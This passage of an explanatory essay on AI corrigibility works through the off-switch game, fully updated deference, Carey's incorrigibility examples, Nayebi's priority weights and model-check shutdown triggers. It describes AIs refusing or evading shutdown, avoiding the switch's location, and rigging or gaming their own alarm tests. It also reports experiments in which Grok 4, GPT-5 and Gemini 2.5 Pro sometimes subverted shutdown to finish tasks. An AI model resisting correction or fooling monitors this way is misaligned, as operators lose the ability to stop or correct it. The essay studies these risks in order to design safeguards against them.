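Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments are consistent with other conclusions, and focuses on the experiment that groups questions by average reasoning length. Harder questions might cause both longer reasoning and more scattered answers. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still much less consistent, although about as accurate. But this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the scatter, since a model may reason for longer when an attempt has already gone wrong. A third post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure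 modes*, argues that the single measure combines at least three problems with different causes and remedies.

The two lines of research are compatible, since a model can have a stable ranking of outcomes and still act erratically on a long task. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged 20 answers before deciding what a model preferred, which removes much of the scatter that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. Both studies used models that are now old, so neither shows how coherent the most capable current systems are.

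Averaging reduces variance but not bias. Suppose a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, giving an error of 0.4 and an error-incoherence of 75%. Averaging 30 independent answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error to 0.11, almost all of it bias. Hägele and colleagues expect something similar if people train capable models on a badly specified objective. Greater capability would reduce both the variance and the model's departures from that objective, but not the gap between the objective and what people intended.

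## Will the agent accept correction once it is confident, or when no hypothesis fits?

Suppose the 60/40 agent has learned a good deal about its values and is about to act on them when its engineers try to switch it off. An agent that is unsure of its values has a reason to let them, because they may know something it doesn't. A simple game makes this reason precise and shows how it weakens as the agent becomes more confident.

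### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants to maximise the person's utility but doesn't know whether the action would be good or bad for her.

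Suppose the 60/40 agent serves its engineers and proposes to build the factory, which is worth +10 if they value paperclips and −10 if they value flourishing. Building it at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent waits, engineers who know what they want will allow the factory if they value paperclips and stop it if they value flourishing, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

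In general, let U be the value of the action and π(U) the probability that the person allows it. The agent's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive if the agent also thinks the action could be either good or bad. As in Good's theorem about free evidence, the agent gains by waiting because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good or bad. The agent must therefore treat her decision as informative. If it thought the switch worked like a coin toss, waiting would be worth only 1, and it would do better to disable the switch.

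People also make mistakes. If the engineer makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. The limit falls as the agent becomes more confident that the factory is good:

| Agent's confidence | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which the agent still waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
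| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

With these equal stakes, the agent defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is, so an agent that is certain defers only to someone who is never wrong. Sometimes we want this. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the same rule would lead an agent that is confident and wrong to ignore correction from its engineers.

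The way people make mistakes matters too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility, which is hardly realistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that errors are rarer when more is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

A larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, she makes the wrong choice 12% of the time when a decision is worth ±10 and 45% of the time when it is worth ±1. An agent that is 60% confident would consult her about the factory but not about the small decision.

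Asking may also lose some value. If it loses 1 unit, the agent stops consulting even a perfect judge once it is 90% confident. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if deferring loses any value, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person. They also simulated 1,000 robots that each learned a person's utility from 30 error-prone choices. Robots that kept only a best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. A designer who discards uncertainty that the evidence hasn't removed can therefore make an agent stop deferring.

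### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the problem, which he calls "fully updated deference", begins before the agent is confident. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his argument with an AI that considers three hypotheses about what people want equally likely: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples at 50% each.

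If the AI picks one of the two, it has an even chance of achieving everything or nothing. If it makes half of each, it achieves half for certain. It could instead let the programmer switch it off, and people would then pursue what they really want. It should accept the shutdown if it expects the result to score more than half of the maximum on the true hypothesis. With a million hypotheses, shutdown would be the best choice even if the expected score were much lower.

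Yudkowsky points out that the AI can instead refuse to be switched off, keep studying people until it knows which hypothesis is right, and then act. If the extra study wastes 5% of the possible value, this option is worth 0.95, so shutdown is better only if people would score above 0.95 without the AI's help. People who want neither paperclips nor staples won't score that high.

The off-switch game leaves out the option of investigating before acting, because the robot moves only once. Suppose the 60/40 agent can settle the question by interviewing the engineers and reading their letters. Investigating first is then worth 6, the same as deferring to a perfect judge and more than the 5 from deferring to an engineer who is wrong one time in ten. The agent still needs evidence from the engineers, but it no longer has a reason to let them control the switch.

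The agent can predict that it will soon know which hypothesis is right, even though conservation of expected evidence doesn't allow it to predict which one. So while it is still uncertain, it already has a reason to protect its future freedom to act. If a designer tries to prevent this by making the answer permanently impossible to learn, nothing people do is evidence of what they want, and the agent has no reason to think they will make good decisions. It will then average over its remaining uncertainty and behave like an agent with a single fixed utility function.

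### Can the agent be confidently wrong?

None of this would matter much if the agent always converged on the right values, since people would then have little reason to correct it. Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game, made this point in an exchange with Yudkowsky that *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reproduces. He objected that the paperclip AI could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every better hypothesis a probability of zero. He added that people would probably be far better off with an AI whose final utility function was slightly wrong than with no AI, if they still got 99.9% of what they could have had.

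Russell also defended the original result, arguing that "keep observing" is itself an action that might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless the AI is sure that people would accept this, it has a reason to ask them first. Russell asked why anyone should mind if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks the AI's average utility function would still be far from human values at that point, under any learning rule people currently know how to write. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to correct the AI. But if the programmers had left out a line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it.

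The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an AI can end up with a wrong model of human values that evidence can't correct. Russell's answer about the prior is incomplete, because in the pre-ticked form example a false belief about how people choose was enough to mislead the 60/40 agent, even though the right hypothesis was in its pool. His figure of 99.9% describes how good the final outcome is for people, not how well the utility function fits the cases they have checked. Two utility functions can match on every outcome anyone has seen and still differ on which outcome is best among those a powerful agent could create.

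Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can produce the same result. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In his example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's actual value and advises the AI. But there is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function contains a sign error that makes it value the bad outcome at +54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says.

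The error leads to disaster in 5% of cases, which costs 2.5 on average. The person can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so she would be better off without the AI. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI sees no benefit in obeying it. Carey then tries several remedies:

| Design | What the faulty AI does | Best expected result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
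| The programmers hard-code shutdown | Shuts down when told to | 0.9 |
| Shutdown is hard-coded, but the AI can avoid the place where the switch works | Avoids it | Negative |
| The AI gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a correct AI also does | 0 |

He also tried making the AI indifferent to shutdown. In the version he tested, this worked if avoiding the switch left the AI worse off, but failed if it left the AI even slightly better off, for example by letting it reuse the switch's parts.

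An uncertain AI is guaranteed to accept correction if its beliefs about the person's values are correct given its evidence, but people most want an off switch when a condition like this has failed. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an AI of this kind will shut down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. Two of these conditions, that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows everything she has observed, are demanding in an emergency.

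### When the person and the AI know different things

An AI that shares a person's goals may also have a good reason not to wait. In the original game, she knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person asks an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has found is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely:

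| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0 she refuses, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and on version 2.0 she agrees, because it is worth 2. The average result is 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. A request then means that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average result rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

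Garber and colleagues show that an AI can defer less when the person knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, she can make better decisions about one type of code, and the best plan is for the AI to run the other type without asking. The average result improves from 1 to 4/3. Making the AI less informed, or letting it send one more kind of message, can also make it wait less often.

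If the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, always waiting is again an optimal plan. In the first example, she would then refuse both bad combinations, and the average result would be 2. But if she can tell the AI everything she has observed, it never needs to wait. This is the problem of fully updated deference again, and it arises even though the AI and the person want exactly the same thing.

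### Deference as a separate goal

One response is to stop relying on uncertainty and make "corrigibility", the willingness to accept correction, a goal in itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result assumes an AI already trying to maximise a person's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts updates. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites a narrower formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the AI should shut down when someone presses a button, shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

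Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the AI five separate goals with very different weights. The weights below are an illustration, for a task worth between −10 and +10:

| Goal | How the AI scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to people | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off | 100 |
| Keep the off switch working | 0 if its chance of working stays the same, less if it changes | 70 |
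| Tell the truth | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 60 |
| Avoid irreversible effects | From 0 down to −1 | 50 |
| Do the task | The value of the result | 1 |

Acting without permission scores 200 less on deference than waiting does. Truthfulness can offset at most 120 of this, caution 50 and the task 20, totalling 190. The remaining goal can't favour acting, because waiting leaves the switch working. So the AI waits even if it is certain that the factory is worth +10 and that the engineers will mistakenly refuse. Nayebi proves that suitable weights make the AI defer in every version of Garber and colleagues' game, whatever each player knows. His version lets the AI send messages, so the AI could tell the person which code it has found instead of running legacy code without asking.

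Nayebi shows that an AI can be corrigible in this sense and still do harm on average, and his proof that people benefit assumes that they refuse whenever they should. The score for truthfulness also doesn't penalize silence, so an AI with a mistaken task goal can keep quiet about whatever would make people stop it. Nayebi extends the guarantee to goals that an AI learns approximately, but the chance of failure grows with the errors in what it learns. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI will ever become incorrigible after someone has tampered with it.

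Benavoli and colleagues give another reason to keep shutdown separate from the task. Suppose obeying a shutdown command earns the AI a bonus of 100 and each task is worth 5. The AI will disobey if it has 21 tasks left, because together they are worth 105. Making the bonus infinite doesn't work, because the AI could no longer rank tasks when infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 10. They propose comparing options by obedience first and by tasks only to break ties, so that no number of tasks can outweigh a shutdown command. Dictionaries order words the same way, by first letter and then by second.

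A strict order of priorities like this suits a clear command such as "shut down" better than a vague rule. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an AI which put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk. They also cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. Those models are more than a year old, but the result shows that models don't always follow the priorities they are given.

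Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also doesn't base oversight entirely on the model's uncertainty. It says that training is imperfect and that a model might have mistaken values without knowing it, but it asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight even when Claude is confident in its own judgement. Claude may object openly or decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage to avoid correction. The constitution describes an overall weighing of priorities, not a strict order, and Anthropic relies on training to instil it. Nayebi's theorem therefore doesn't cover it, and experiments would have to test whether Claude defers when confident.

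### When people can't rank the options

An AI may also override people because it mistakes a hard choice for an error. Benavoli and colleagues attribute this to a common way of collecting preferences, in which people must choose one of two answers and can't say that neither is better.

Suppose a person judges a new park and the existing woodland by two values, recreation and wildlife. The park scores 8 and 2, and the woodland 3 and 6. If she has to choose, the weight she gives to recreation is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. She picks the woodland at 0.4 and the park otherwise. An AI that assumes she has one fixed utility function might settle on a weight of 0.5, which makes the park worth 5 and the woodland 4.5. It then regards her choice as a mistake whenever she picks the woodland, which is a third of the time. Letting her decide is therefore worth 4.83 on average, less than the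 park's 5, so the AI builds the park itself.

If she can say that neither option is better, she keeps the woodland until someone finds an option she clearly prefers. An AI that learns both of her values can see that the woodland is worse for recreation and better for wildlife, so it has no basis for calling her decision a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when a rational person can leave options unranked, the AI can do no better than defer to her.

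This result allows the AI to defer but doesn't require it to. Neither deferring nor building the park is worse than the other, so the AI still needs a rule that tells it to defer in such cases. Incomplete preferences also don't help when people make mistakes. An AI that is certain of both values, and knows that the person sometimes misjudges them, will still do better by its own standards if it decides without her.

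### None of the above

The agent described so far trusts its list of hypotheses. Under the last of the five criteria, it should consider that the whole list may be wrong, and if nothing fits, it should shut down and send its operators an error log. The agent could then still have a reason to defer after comparing all its hypotheses. In practice, it is hard to tell when the evidence favours the conclusion that none of them is right.

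Recall the evidence that had a 1 in 1,000 chance under paperclips and a 1 in 10,000 chance under flourishing, which raised the agent's credence in paperclips to 94%. Suppose the agent had instead kept 1% for "none of the above" and divided the other 99% in the usual 60/40 ratio. Bayes' rule now needs to know how likely the evidence was if neither hypothesis is true:

| Chance of the evidence if neither hypothesis is true | Resulting credence in "none of the above" |
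|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

The phrase "none of the above" doesn't determine which row to use. The agent could calculate the chance only by listing everything else it might value, deciding how likely each possibility is, and averaging their predictions, and if it could do that, it wouldn't need a catch-all.

The designer could pick a prediction for the catch-all, for example that people choose the clinic and the warehouse equally often. This sometimes works. When people chose the clinic 55% of the time, an agent with only two hypotheses became 99% sure of flourishing after about 59 choices. An agent that also gave the catch-all a 1% prior had about 26% credence in it by then, and more than 99% after about 185 choices. But in the case of the form with the ticked box, people chose the clinic 40% of the time, which is almost as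 close to the 30% that paperclips predicts as to the catch-all's 50%. The two-hypothesis agent became wrongly convinced of paperclips after about 25 choices, and adding the catch-all would correct this only after about 3,500.

Open-minded Bayesianism, a proposal from the philosophy of science, leaves the catch-all's prediction undefined. The agent can say only that the paperclip hypothesis is 94% likely if one of its hypotheses is right. If someone later thinks of a new hypothesis, the agent gives it part of the probability reserved for the catch-all and checks how well it would have predicted the old evidence. This is an honest way to handle a gap in the list, but an undefined probability can't cross a threshold, so the agent needs another signal for when to stop.

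### What should trigger the shutdown?

A model check supplies such a signal by testing whether the leading hypothesis predicts well enough, regardless of how well its rivals do. If the flourishing hypothesis is true, the agent should see the clinic chosen about 70 times in every 100. The chance of seeing 55 or fewer is about 1 in 900, so a count of 55 suggests that something is wrong, even if the paperclips hypothesis predicted that count less well.

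The designer has to choose a cut-off. Suppose the agent checks 100 new choices every day and shuts down if the count is too low. The table compares the chance of a false alarm during a year in which flourishing is right with the chance of catching the problem on a given day when the true rate is 55%:

| Shut down if the clinic count is | False alarm within a year | Problem caught on a given day |
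|---|---|---|
| 54 or fewer | 18% | 46% |
| 50 or fewer | 0.8% | 18% |
| 46 or fewer | 0.02% | 4% |

The right cut-off depends on the damage the agent could do while it waits. If it can do irreversible damage in one day, the operators should accept many false alarms. If mistakes are easy to undo, they can require clearer evidence.

An agent with a definite credence in "none of the above" can apply the same trade-off. Suppose acting gains 10 if its list of hypotheses contains the truth and loses 90 if it doesn't, while shutting down is worth 0. The agent should then shut down once its credence in "none of the above" reaches 10%. However, "none of the above" doesn't include a utility function, so the agent can't work out the loss of 90 or the value of 0 from it. The designer must supply both numbers, and in doing so builds in a preference for shutting down.

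Carey examines a check that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The AI follows a person's instructions for a fixed number of steps, then tests how well its model would have predicted those instructions. If the model did well, the AI begins to act on its own judgement; otherwise, it defers to the person permanently.

Carey shows how this can fail. Suppose the human always chooses a good action over a bad one, but the AI's software treats the two as the same action. The AI predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the AI will ignore every later instruction to shut down. No cut-off would have caught this, because the AI's record of the evidence already contained the mistake.

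An agent could also avoid triggering the alarm on purpose. If it expects a shutdown to interfere with its current goals, it has a reason to ask only questions whose answers its favourite hypothesis predicts well, or to adopt a hypothesis so vague that no evidence would count against it. Carey's faulty AI did something similar when it took a route that avoided the off switch. The operators can reduce the danger by choosing the test cases themselves and keeping a record that the agent can't edit.

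The opposite problem arises if the agent gains from setting off the alarm. An agent with a large reward for shutting down might report that no hypothesis fits in order to collect that reward. An outsider could also feed the agent strange evidence to disable it. And if the agent expects its operators to respond to an error log by giving it a hypothesis that is easier to satisfy, it can use the alarm as another way to rig what it learns.

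Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that can override the rest of the AI even if its reward function, prior or list of actions contains serious errors. The AI should also have no incentive to damage the module and a slight incentive to keep it. A separate monitor could run the model check and send the result to this module. The operators would then need to trust the monitor's data and the module, but not the agent's assessment of its own hypotheses.
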